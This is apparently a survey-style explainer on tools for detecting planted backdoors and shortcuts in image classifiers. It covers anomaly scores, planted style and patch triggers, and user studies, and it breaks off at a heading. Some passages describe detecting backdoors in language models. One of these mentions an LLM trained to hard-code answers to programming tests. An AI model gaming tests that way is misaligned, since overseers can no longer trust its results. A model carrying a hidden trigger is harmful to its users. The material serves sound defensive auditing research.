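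Because this test doesn't require marking where the cue is in the image, it can include cues that cover the whole image and alterations that have no location.

### Stark and subtle alterations

The researchers altered the models' training in seven ways.

| Alteration | What the model trained on | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise training | Pictures with random noise added | Stark |
| Adversarial training | Pictures changed slightly so as to cause mistakes | Stark |
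| Restyled images | Pictures repainted in other artistic styles | Stark |
| Overlaid class numbers | Pictures with the number of the class written on them | Subtle |
| Backdoor | Some pictures with a trigger and the attacker's chosen label | Subtle |
| Missing class | Pictures from all classes but one | Subtle |
| Blurred faces | Pictures in which people's faces are blurred | Subtle |

The stark alterations lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. The model trained on restyled images, for example, had an accuracy of only 0.602, so a developer would have noticed a problem without any explanation tool. Explanation tools are most needed for the subtle alterations, which barely affect the ordinary test score. A model trained without one of 1,000 equally common classes loses at most about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

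Some of these models do not rely on a hidden cue. Those with a missing class have not learned to recognize that class, and noise training changes which features a model uses without adding a new one.

### The anomaly score

Let $D(F, G)$ be the distance between the explanations that a tool gives for models $F$ and $G$ on the same picture, averaged over a set of pictures. For normal models $N_1, \dots, N_{12}$, the anomaly score of a model $F$ is a ratio of two average distances:

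$$A(F) = \frac{\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i} D(F, N_i)}{\frac{1}{66}\sum_{i<j} D(N_i, N_j)}$$

An altered model's score is its average distance from the twelve normal models, divided by the average distance between two normal models across all 66 pairs. Each normal model also gets a score, based on its distance from the other eleven. A tool detects an altered model if that model scores higher than every normal model.

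To illustrate with invented distances, suppose two normal models' explanations are 0.40 apart on average, and the most unusual normal model is 0.44 from the others. Its score is $0.44/0.40 = 1.10$, so a suspect model has to score more than 1.10 to be detected. The tool detects a suspect at an average distance of 0.46, which scores 1.15, but misses one at 0.43, which scores 1.075, even though that suspect's explanations are further from the normal ones than the 0.40 average.

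Dividing by the normal distance matters because tools differ in how much their output depends on the seed. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks while varying one source of chance at a time. Networks with similar accuracy that predicted the same class for the same input could still have different attribution maps. But *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent across ten seeds of the same architecture, and that LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85. A raw distance that is ordinary variation for one tool could therefore be a sign of a problem for another.

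If a thirteenth normal model is as likely as any of the other twelve to get the highest score, the rule has a 1 in 13 chance, or about 8%, of falsely flagging it. Someone who runs five tools and reacts to any alarm could face a false-alarm rate of up to 38%.

### What the five tools detected

Denain and Steinhardt tested five tools, including Integrated Gradients and Caricatures. Caricatures records how one layer of the network responds to a photograph, then searches for a synthetic picture that produces an exaggerated version of the same response. People can look at this picture to see what the layer has detected.

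For detection, the researchers used 50 pictures sampled from ImageNet. All five tools detected the model trained on restyled images, and they could generally detect stark alterations. None detected the blurred-face model or any of the missing-class models. The results for the other two subtle alterations depended on the tool:

| Alteration | Integrated Gradients | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaid class numbers | 100% | 25% |
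| Backdoor | 17% | 100% |
| Missing class | 0% | 0% |
| Blurred faces | 0% | 0% |

Integrated Gradients identified every overlaid-number model using ordinary photographs, better than Adebayo and colleagues' results with hospital tags would suggest. But as with the classifiers that Cardozo and colleagues trained on heat maps, it may have detected the altered training data in general rather than the models' reliance on the numbers.

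Integrated Gradients' detection rate of 17% was only about twice the rate expected for normal models, so it provided little evidence about backdoors. Running both tools would have caught every model in these two groups, but with a false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

With other distance measures, some tools detected one of the three missing-class models, and Caricatures of one layer detected the blurred-face model. These exceptions are weak evidence, because testing many combinations of tool, layer and distance measure makes chance detections more likely.

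Denain and Steinhardt consider their test easy. The tester has a dozen normal models for comparison, and a computer measures the differences, so nobody has to notice or understand them. A tool's failure to detect an altered model under these conditions is therefore strong evidence against it, but detection doesn't show that a person looking at the pictures would have spotted the problem.

### Finding the pictures that cause the trouble

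In a second task, localisation, the tester has an altered model and wants to know which inputs make it behave abnormally. For each altered model, Denain and Steinhardt compared 40 normal pictures with 40 abnormal ones, such as those containing a backdoor trigger. A useful tool should give the abnormal pictures higher anomaly scores. The researchers measured this with AUROC, on which guessing gives 50%.

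The tools generally failed at this too, but two of them reached an AUROC of 85% to 87% on the blurred-face model, which no tool had detected.

Localisation can succeed where detection fails because detection averages over pictures that the alteration may not affect. In the invented example, suppose the suspect's explanations are 0.60 from the normal ones on 3 of the 50 pictures and 0.40 away on the rest. The average is

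$$\frac{3 \times 0.60 + 47 \times 0.40}{50} = 0.412,$$

which gives a score of 1.03, well below the 1.10 needed for detection. Yet the three affected pictures score 1.5 each, and a tester who ranked the pictures one by one would find them at the top.

The 40 abnormal pictures also make localisation easier than it would be in practice, because an auditor who suspects nothing has no such set. Ranking a large, varied collection by anomaly score would still be worth trying, because the auditor would learn more from a group of high-scoring pictures that all contain faces than from a single score for the whole model.

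The choice of test pictures also affects tools that compare networks' internal activity directly. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 measures of how similar this activity is between networks. They trained groups of networks on data in which a planted shortcut matched the label to different degrees, then checked whether the measures rated networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. For a standard image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, 17 of the 24 measures separated the groups almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.97 out of 1. But the test pictures contained the shortcut features, assigned at random, so the networks had something to respond to differently. Pictures without these features would be a harder test. The measures did much worse on the language model BERT with film reviews, where none scored above 0.64.

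### When the normal models share the flaw

The 12 normal models learned from the same data. If an ordinary X-ray dataset contains a hospital tag that predicts the diagnosis, all the networks trained on it may use the tag, and a suspect network that does the same will get a normal score. The test detects departures from usual behaviour, so it can catch an attacker's backdoor but may miss a shortcut that every developer's model learns.

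The tools made the opposite error on the model trained on restyled images. Researchers use this training to reduce texture bias, a known weakness, so this model was probably less biased than the normal ones, yet all five tools marked it as the anomaly.

To find a flaw in the training data, an auditor would need reference models trained on different data, for example X-rays from other hospitals. Those models would also differ from the suspect model in harmless ways, and the auditor would have to work out which differences matter.

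### Comparing with fewer normal models, or none

Most users don't have 12 normal versions of the model they are checking. Someone with an ImageNet classifier of the same design could reuse the networks that Denain and Steinhardt released, but a hospital with a purchased X-ray model could not.

A developer who updates a model may still have a trusted earlier version. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, use this to look for backdoors. Their method, MIST, repeatedly trains networks on trusted data, fine-tunes them on more trusted data, and records how the distribution of activity inside them shifts. If $\mu$ is the average of these shifts, $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together, and $s$ is the shift after the suspicious update, the method calculates

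$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

and flags the update if $D^2$ is too large. Like the anomaly score, this measures a difference relative to normal variation. It uses only clean pictures, so the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. Across four datasets and eight kinds of attack, its average accuracy was 0.95 after one update and 0.89 after several. This supports the finding that backdoors leave traces in a network's response to ordinary pictures. However, the method still needs trusted data and a clean starting point, so a shortcut in the original training data would become part of the baseline.

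Other tools compare the suspect model with only one other. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) look for pictures that one network treats as similar and the other does not, and show them to the user in small grids. In one test, they removed the concept "spotted wing" from a bird classifier's description of each picture. The grids for the altered version mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while those for the full version showed only birds with spotted wings. Unlike an anomaly score, the grids give the user something to interpret. But a difference between two models doesn't show which one is at fault, and two models with the same shortcut may show no difference.

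Researchers have gone further with language models by comparing those from different manufacturers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for features of internal activity that distinguish, for example, a Llama model from a Qwen model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) needs only the two models' answers to the same prompts, which another language model uses to propose differences in behaviour.

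An auditor can also build a reference from the suspect model itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean public language model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not behaviour that those prompts never trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts to find where they still differ. One suspect had a backdoor that fired when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. On prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter, the difference between the models was about six standard deviations above average, which would give an auditor a strong lead on the trigger.

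The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method struggles with arbitrary triggers that have no related prompts, such as a random string of characters. Its most serious limit for hidden failures is that the copy will learn any flaw that ordinary inputs activate, so the comparison would not reveal a shortcut based on a common image background.

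*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares a new input with a small set of trusted inputs within the same network, so it needs no second model. The method changes the network's weights slightly many times and records the error on each input, using the network's own prediction as the label for the new one. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their errors tend to rise and fall together. The errors on an input with a backdoor trigger should therefore correlate less with those on the trusted inputs. On backdoored image models, the method had an average effectiveness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It could replace the normal models in localisation, but only if an input with the trigger turns up and the trusted inputs don't depend on the same flaw.

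Denain and Steinhardt suggest replacing the normal models with a specification of what the model is supposed to do, so that any departure from it would count as an anomaly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes a step in this direction by comparing the concepts a model has learned with those people expect it to use. A specification could expose a flaw shared by every available model. For an X-ray classifier, it might require predictions to depend on the lungs and not on markers at the edge of the picture. It is much harder to write a specification that also rules out cues nobody has thought of.

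After a tool flags a problem, someone still has to work out what is wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this step in their language models with planted behaviours. An audit succeeded only if an AI investigator named the behaviour in one of ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. A tool that generated many varied pieces of text for the model to continue raised this to 58.0%, while tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less. In one model trained to hard-code the answers to programming tests, one of these internal tools found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

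## Image styles planted as triggers, and tools that try to depict or name them

An anomaly score can show that a model is unusual, but an auditor also needs to know which cue is responsible. Image-synthesis tools are meant to depict that cue. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested whether people could recognise planted cues from the synthesised images.

Researchers planted twelve triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each of which leads the network to one particular wrong answer. For example, the network tends to classify a picture containing a fork as a cicada, and it usually classifies a ladle repainted in wood grain as a capuchin monkey.

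| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often they produce the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object that is naturally in the scene | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles work on any picture. The others work only on pictures of a particular class, such as wallets for the green star and ladles for the wood grain. Casper and colleagues consider the objects the most realistic triggers, because any network trained on ImageNet learns similar links, such as one between forks and food.

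### A cue without an outline

A fork has an outline, so a tool can draw it and a person can recognise it. Wood grain is a property of the whole picture. Programs that repaint photographs commonly describe a style by the visual features that occur together in it. If $F_i(p)$ is the strength of feature $i$ (such as the colour brown, or a thin dark line) at position $p$, the style is the set of values

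$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

The sum runs over every position, so moving the features around together doesn't change it, and the description contains no information about shape or location.

Most synthesis tools look for a patch to paste onto a picture, or for a picture that strongly activates one unit of the network. A style, however, exists only as a change to another picture. The wood-grain trigger works only on ladles, so even a perfect drawing of it would have to show a ladle in wood grain, which a viewer might mistake for an ordinary wooden one.

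### Sixteen attribution tools and an edge filter

Casper and colleagues first tested feature attribution, and made the task easy by using pictures that already contained a trigger. They ran 16 attribution tools on 100 pictures with patch triggers, using the ResNet-50 and an older network, VGG-19. For each heat map $a$, they calculated its correlation with a mask $m$ that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere:

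$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, m)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_m}$$

The baseline was an edge filter, as in other studies. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the effect on the output, consistently beat it. Five other tools, including plain gradients and LIME, did modestly better than the filter on average, and the other ten did not. Occlusion may have succeeded because it is itself a small intervention test, but it has known trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

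Like other scores based on a cue's location, this one doesn't work for styles, because the mask would be 1 everywhere and $\sigma_m$ would be zero.

### A thousand people choose among eight options

For the second test, the tools had no pictures with triggers in them. Casper and colleagues compared nine synthesis methods:

- Four versions of feature visualisation adjust a picture until it strongly activates a unit in the network.
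- TABOR and adversarial patches adjust the pixels of a possible trigger until it produces the target answer.
- Two versions of robust feature-level adversaries adjust an image generator instead of the pixels, so that the patches look more like real things.
- SNAFUE starts from such patches and searches 265,457 real images for ones that the network represents in a similar way.

TABOR's designers had small triggers in mind, so for the styles the researchers let it change the whole picture.

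The researchers recruited 1,000 people and divided them into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw pictures from one method, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For every trigger, participants looked at ten pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning.

With the best single method, people got the right answer 49% of the time. People who saw all the pictures did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method succeeded in helping people identify the styles, even though the styles affected the network's answers at least as reliably as most of the patches and far more reliably than the objects. How strongly a model relies on a cue is therefore a poor guide to how easily these tools can depict it.

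A score somewhat above 12.5% on a single style is not convincing evidence of success. If 100 people guess at random among eight options, there is about a 2% chance that at least 20 of them are right. With four styles and nine methods there are 36 such scores, so guessing alone would produce a score that high about once on average. People also don't guess evenly when a picture is useless, so the multiple-choice format can make a failed method look successful. Casper and colleagues suspect that TABOR's pictures, which were essentially noise, sometimes looked more like the correct style than like the alternatives.

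The format also helped participants because the right answer was always on the list, whereas an auditor who sees a strange texture has no list to choose from.

### The SaTML competition

The researchers then opened the problem to others in a competition at the 2024 Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning conference (SaTML). *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* noted that the styles had been the hardest triggers to discover and invited methods suited to them. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes two tasks. In the main task, entrants had to beat the 49% record with a new method. They submitted ten images or captions for each of the twelve triggers, and the organisers showed these submissions to 100 people. In the other task, entrants had to identify four secret object triggers by any means.

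*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition's entries, including RFLA-Gen2, with which Yun and colleagues set a new record. RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer. It penalises patches that resemble the target class, and uses a clean network to identify confusions that only the altered network makes.

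FEUD, from Carnegie Mellon University, came second. It estimates a trigger by adjusting pixels, has another model describe the result, and then gives the image and the description to an image generator to produce a clearer picture. TextCAVs, which tests the network against written concepts, came third. Prototype Generation, which draws varied examples of what the network associates with a class, came fourth.

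These were the guesses for the secret triggers, with each trigger's success rate in brackets:

| Tool | Spoon (24%) | Carrot (32%) | Chair (18%) | Potted plant (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
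| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

This result is better than the survey scores because the entrants had no list of options, although they knew that each trigger was an ordinary object. Four of the five entries identified the chair, even though it changed the network's answer in only 18% of pictures.

Two of SNAFUE's wrong guesses show a common way for such tools to fail. The carrot made the network output "drum", and SNAFUE suggested a barrel. The potted plant made it output "punching bag", and SNAFUE suggested boxing gloves. A search for whatever raises the score for "drum" may find things that look like drums. Prototype Generation had a related problem, as strong natural features of a class tended to obscure the planted ones.

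FEUD's captions for the style triggers, listed on the tool's public code page (Moore and Shriver, *feud*), were fluent but wrong. The caption for elephant skin, whose target class is ice cream, describes a plate of food with a banana. The caption for the jaguar style, whose target is a breed of dog, describes a dog in the grass, and the one for wood grain describes a flock of birds on a tree branch. By contrast, the captions for the smiley, clownfish, fork and doughnut are easy to match to the trigger. A user who read the wood grain caption might start looking for birds, whereas one who saw only noise would know that the tool had failed.

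By the end of the competition, several methods had helped people identify all the patches and objects, but the styles remained hard to identify. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to interpret styles, or that survey participants may find styles too hard to recognise in any depiction.

RFLA-Gen2 and the automated version of TextCAVs also relied on a clean network for comparison, so, like the anomaly score, they could miss a flaw that comes from ImageNet itself.

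### TextCAVs: testing a model against sentences

TCAV needs a set of example pictures for every concept, so testing a new idea is slow. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, replace the pictures with words. They use CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching text similar lists of numbers. They then train a simple linear conversion $h$ from CLIP's numbers to the internal activity of the model under test, by minimising

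$$\lVert h(I_{\text{CLIP}}) - I_{\text{model}} \rVert^2$$

over many pictures, where $I_{\text{CLIP}}$ and $I_{\text{model}}$ are the two models' representations of the same picture. A second conversion runs the other way, and further terms penalise pictures and texts that change when converted there and back.

If CLIP represents a phrase $c$ as $t_c$, then $h(t_c)$ is a direction in the tested model's activity. In the model's last layer, the score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of that activity, with weights $w_k$. The model's sensitivity to the phrase is

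$$S_{c,k} = w_k \cdot h(t_c)$$

Once $h$ is ready, testing a phrase takes little more than a multiplication, so a user can test thousands and add new ones as they think of them.

To test the method on a known bias, Nicolson and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with written reports. They trained one model on the standard data. For another, they removed every patient who had atelectasis (a partly or fully collapsed lung) but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every patient with atelectasis left in the training data had a visible device.

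They then ranked 5,000 sentences from the radiologists' reports by each model's sensitivity. For atelectasis, 44 of the biased model's top 50 sentences referred to devices, compared with 13 for the standard model. 4% of the biased model's top sentences related to the disease, compared with 56% for the standard model. The biased model's AUROC for atelectasis was 0.68 on the ordinary test set and 0.81 on a test set with the same bias, which suggests that it used the devices.

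The 44 sentences would probably alert an unsuspecting user. This improves on the version of TCAV that Adebayo and colleagues tested, in which a list of anatomical concepts gave no warning. The 13 device sentences for the standard model are harder to interpret. That model may also have relied somewhat on devices, or the sentences may be noise. Nicolson and colleagues list an imperfect conversion and noisy gradients as possible causes.

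The test also suited the method, because radiologists routinely mention tubes and pacemakers. A report is unlikely to mention that a scanner's images are slightly darker, so ranking report sentences would not reveal a model's reliance on that difference. For the SaTML competition, a language model produced the starting list by suggesting words similar to ImageNet class names. Such a list favours objects, and a user who wanted to test "wood grain" would have to think of it and type it in.

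### DEXTER: filling in the blanks

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to fill the blanks in a sentence such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". An image generator turns the sentence into a picture, and the classifier scores it. The system repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, adjusting its choice of words to raise the score for one class. Another model then captions 50 successful pictures and writes a report on what the class seems to depend on. The method needs only the classifier and no training data.

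On Waterbirds, the standard dataset in which backgrounds predict the type of bird, the words were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. The researchers used these words to sort the training pictures by background, then retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training.

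Carnemolla and colleagues tested the main cue from each of 30 reports on ImageNet classes. They generated 100 pictures from a prompt that named only the class and 100 from a prompt that added the cue. The classifier recognised the class in 64.7% of the first set and 81.1% of the second. Adding the cue raised the recognition rate for 20 classes, left it unchanged for seven and lowered it for three. For "rifle", adding people in dark clothing lowered it by 17 percentage points.

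This is a loose intervention test, because an extra phrase can change much more of a generated picture than the cue. Some cues may also describe the object itself. A higher score shows that the phrase leads to pictures the classifier recognises, but that is not enough to show that the classifier relies on something irrelevant.

A study with 100 participants also tested reports on a planted bias. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. Participants rated reports on this classifier and a balanced one an average of 4.01 out of 5 for describing whether gender bias was present. But the questions told them whether the bias was there, so the study measures how well a report matches a known answer, not whether it would help someone who doesn't already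 suspect a bias.

The reports are less clear than the score suggests. For the younger group, the report on the biased classifier lists skin tone and idealised facial features before "a slight focus" on men. The researchers had not planted a skin-tone bias. The classifier might still have one, but a developer would have to test every item on the list to find out.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

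A cue may also be easier to find inside the network. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) study vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them together. They train a second network to imitate part of the transformer's computation using a few active features at a time. People interpret each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. The weights between features show which ones tend to influence which others.

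For a given class, the method starts from the feature that most influences the class score. It then flags features that are strongly connected to it but rarely active alongside it in pictures of the class. The researchers report two examples from an ImageNet model: graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both match earlier findings by other researchers.

To check the connections, Chen and colleagues took the ten features most strongly connected to a class and replaced them with their average values. One model's accuracy over 50 classes fell from 0.60 to 0.22, whereas replacing random features did not lower it. This shows that the model relies on the strongly connected features, but it does not show that the flagged features are irrelevant to the task.

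In a further test on Waterbirds, Chen and colleagues switched off features that appeared to represent backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.71 for water birds on land and fell only from 0.98 to 0.95 for land birds on land. They needed training pictures sorted by background to choose which features to switch off, so they already knew the shortcut. They did not run a user study.

The rule for flagging features can miss hidden failures because it treats a feature as "causal" if it has a strong connection and is often active in pictures of the class. A hospital tag that appears on every X-ray of one class would meet both conditions. Chen and colleagues combine pictures from three datasets to reduce this problem, but that helps only if the cue is less common in the other datasets. Graffiti is easier to flag because most freight cars don't have any.

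### Removing one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use a simpler procedure. Their transformers divide each picture into 196 patches and can process a picture with a patch missing, so there is no need to paint over it. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's confidence in the correct class and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ its confidence without patch $k$, the influence of the patch is $\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$. The main score compares the most influential patch outside a box drawn around the object with the most influential one inside it:

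$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\in\,\text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

If removing a patch with a watermark lowers the confidence by 0.30, and removing any patch on the object lowers it by at most 0.10, the score is 3. A score above 1 suggests a spurious cue.

In ImageNet, the method identified watermarks and people next to sports equipment. The classes with the highest average scores included "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", partly because these objects are tiny and the models rely on their surroundings. On mammograms, it found cases where the models used tissue outside the breast. The method doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance, but it does need a person to draw the box. Some boxes cover only part of the object, which causes false alarms.

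Kang and colleagues did not validate the scores against known spurious cues, and their study had no human participants. They compared the method on 4,375 pictures with another test, which adds noise inside or outside the object. The two agreed on 59.5% to 79.5% of the pictures, depending on the model and the version of the score. The lower figure may be little better than chance, since two unrelated tests that each flag 30% of pictures would agree 58% of the time.

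The method is poorly suited to a style. If a whole picture is in wood grain, removing one patch leaves the style in the other 195, so the model's confidence may hardly change. The style also covers the object, so any effect inside the box would look like legitimate evidence.

### Cues without a ready name

The published studies of DEXTER, concept circuits and token-based detection don't include a style planted as a trigger, such as wood grain, so they don't show whether these tools could find one. The cues they report are mostly things with a common name, such as woods, lakes, graffiti, bird feeders and watermarks. Tissue outside the breast is less familiar, but it occupies a particular part of the image. Researchers found texture bias, the natural failure most like a planted style, by using specially made pictures instead of these tools.

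The designs of the tools partly explain this pattern. DEXTER's template begins "a picture of a", which favours a noun. In DEXTER's user study, participants also compared generated pictures with regions that a heat map highlighted. They preferred DEXTER for similarities of meaning and context, but an older tool, DiffExplainer, for shape, texture and colour. DiffExplainer steers the image generator with numbers that need not correspond to any words, so some information about texture may be lost when a tool has to express it in words. Concept circuits contain features for colours and patterns, such as "blue" and "grid", but the two spurious cues that Chen and colleagues report are both things people can point to.

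The nearest case comes from SNAFUE, which Casper and colleagues also ran on an ImageNet network without planted triggers. They found that pasting in pictures of parallel lines could make the network label an image "spatula". The lines were stripes and bars from many different objects, and people could see what the pictures had in common. When the researchers gave ChatGPT captions of the pictures and asked for the common feature, it found none. Newer models would probably do better, but a caption that lists the objects in a picture can still leave out the pattern the pictures share.

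## Finding planted biases with explanations and with sorted pictures: user studies

People can often learn what a classifier relies on by looking at its answers to many pictures, without any explanation tool. Twitter users found this way that the site's image-cropping program favoured white people. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanation tools help people find biases better than looking at the classifier's answers does.

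### Two invented animals

Their pictures come from Two4Two, a program that draws two invented animals called Peeky and Stretchy, so participants have no prior ideas about how to tell them apart. Each animal has four blocks for a spine and four for legs. One pair of legs is always extended, while the other pair sits closer to the middle of the body in a Peeky and further out in a Stretchy.

Leg position runs from 0 to 1. Peekies range up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48 up. Between 0.48 and 0.52 both animals are equally likely, so a classifier that uses only the legs can do no better than chance there.

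The researchers planted two biases, one in colour and one in the shape of the blocks. Peekies tend to be blue and Stretchies red in the ambiguous range, so colour helps to tell them apart when the legs don't. Outside that range the colours gradually even out, which makes the link hard to notice. Clear Peekies consist mostly of cubes and clear Stretchies mostly of spheres, but shape is random in the ambiguous range, so it adds nothing to what the legs show. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the animal.

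Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, had checked that such biases are subtle. They used a version of the data with biases in colour and rotation, and showed 30 people pictures from it sorted by a classifier's score. The leg position was obvious to 83% of the participants, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Sixt and colleagues tested what their own classifier had learned by redrawing pictures with a single attribute changed and comparing the model's scores. This intervention test has very clean inputs, since the program that draws the pictures can change an animal's colour and leave everything else the same.

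| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Posture: bending | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Posture: rotation about the vertical axis | 3.5% | 0.001 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

$R^2$ is the share of variation in the model's score changes that a straight line fitted to the attribute explains. When it is close to 0, changing the attribute sometimes changes the score, but in no consistent direction.

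Sixt and colleagues counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. They could separate shape from posture only by $R^2$, because bending the animal flipped almost as many predictions as changing its blocks. A participant who called posture relevant was wrong by the study's standard, but the answer was not absurd.

### Three displays of fifty pictures

The classifier was an invertible network, which can also run backwards and turn its internal features into a picture. It was 96.7% accurate. If $z = \varphi(x)$ are the features of picture $x$, the score is $f(x) = w^\top z + b$, and its sign decides between the two animals. To make a counterfactual, the researchers added a multiple of $w$ to the features and ran the network backwards:

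$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) = \alpha\, w^\top w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far the score moves. These counterfactuals can change several attributes at once, so they isolate a single attribute less well than the redrawn pictures in the intervention test.

Each participant saw one of three displays, all with ten rows of five pictures:

- **Sorted pictures:** ordinary pictures in five columns, from "very certain" for one animal through "unsure" to "very certain" for the other.
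- **Counterfactuals:** in each row, one animal gradually changes as the model's score rises.
- **Concepts:** each row has pictures that share a pattern of activity inside the network, with the matching regions highlighted. An algorithm had discovered the patterns, and their correlations with the score were only 0.21 to 0.34.

The researchers registered their hypotheses and statistical tests before collecting data. Participants watched three training videos, and anyone who failed a comprehension test twice had to leave. The rest judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model, gave written reasons, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. In a preliminary study with the sorted pictures, only 49% of 43 people found the colour bias, so a better tool could still raise that share.

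Two annotators removed 48 of the 240 people who finished the main study because their written answers looked copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. That left 192. They removed 9 people from the sorted-picture group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If the explanations had confused some of those people, removing them makes the explanations look slightly better than they are.

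### What people found

| Correct answers | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Results with counterfactuals and sorted pictures did not differ statistically significantly overall, but counterfactuals did better on some attributes and worse on others. They helped people find the colour bias, which was the hardest cue to see in the sorted pictures. But 13 of the 62 people who saw counterfactuals wrongly called the background relevant, compared with 3 of the 71 who saw sorted pictures. Sixt and colleagues had not registered these comparisons in advance, though the differences for legs,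 colour and background remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The counterfactuals caused the mistakes about the background. The background shifted by 0.045 on average along a row, on a scale of about 0 to 1, according to a second network trained to measure each attribute. Twenty-one people noticed a change in the background, and 12 of them concluded that it mattered. The size of a change is also an unreliable measure of how much the classifier relies on an attribute. Shape changed more along the rows than colour did (0.624 versus 0.440), although the classifier relied more on colour.

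The concept display misled participants. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and answering "relevant" every time would have scored 60%. Of the 59 people who saw this display, 48 called the background relevant, but only 27 called the legs relevant, even though the legs were the feature the model used most.

Sorted pictures did well partly because the test suited them. They show which attributes correlate with the model's answers, whether or not the model uses those attributes. Colour influenced the model more than shape did, but far more people found the shape bias than the colour bias, probably because the difference in shape is obvious between the two outer columns. The study included no attribute that correlated with one of the animals but that the model ignored. Sorted pictures would probably have led people to mistake such an attribute for a bias, and only changing the attribute would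 have revealed the error.

### Why people missed the colour

Participants' written reasons show how they went wrong. Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so users can't tell from a highlighted animal which of them matters. One participant in the concept group noticed that some rows highlighted the animal and not the background, "so it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Another expected a display about the legs to highlight only the legs and the neighbouring blocks of the spine, but every picture had at least the whole animal highlighted. A more accurate map wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would highlight the same pixels for all three attributes.

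Many people also expected a relevant cue to hold in every picture. One person who saw both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies rejected colour, reasoning that if it mattered, each animal "would be in one color". Most people who reasoned like this missed the colour bias. Those who thought in terms of likelihood did better. One wrote that Peeky was "more likely to be blue" and that exceptions didn't rule colour out.

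The habit of expecting a cue to appear every time also matters beyond the invented animals, because shortcuts in real data usually have exceptions. Most of the horse photographs lacked the copyright tag, so a user with this habit would have dismissed it.

### Rating a model for sale

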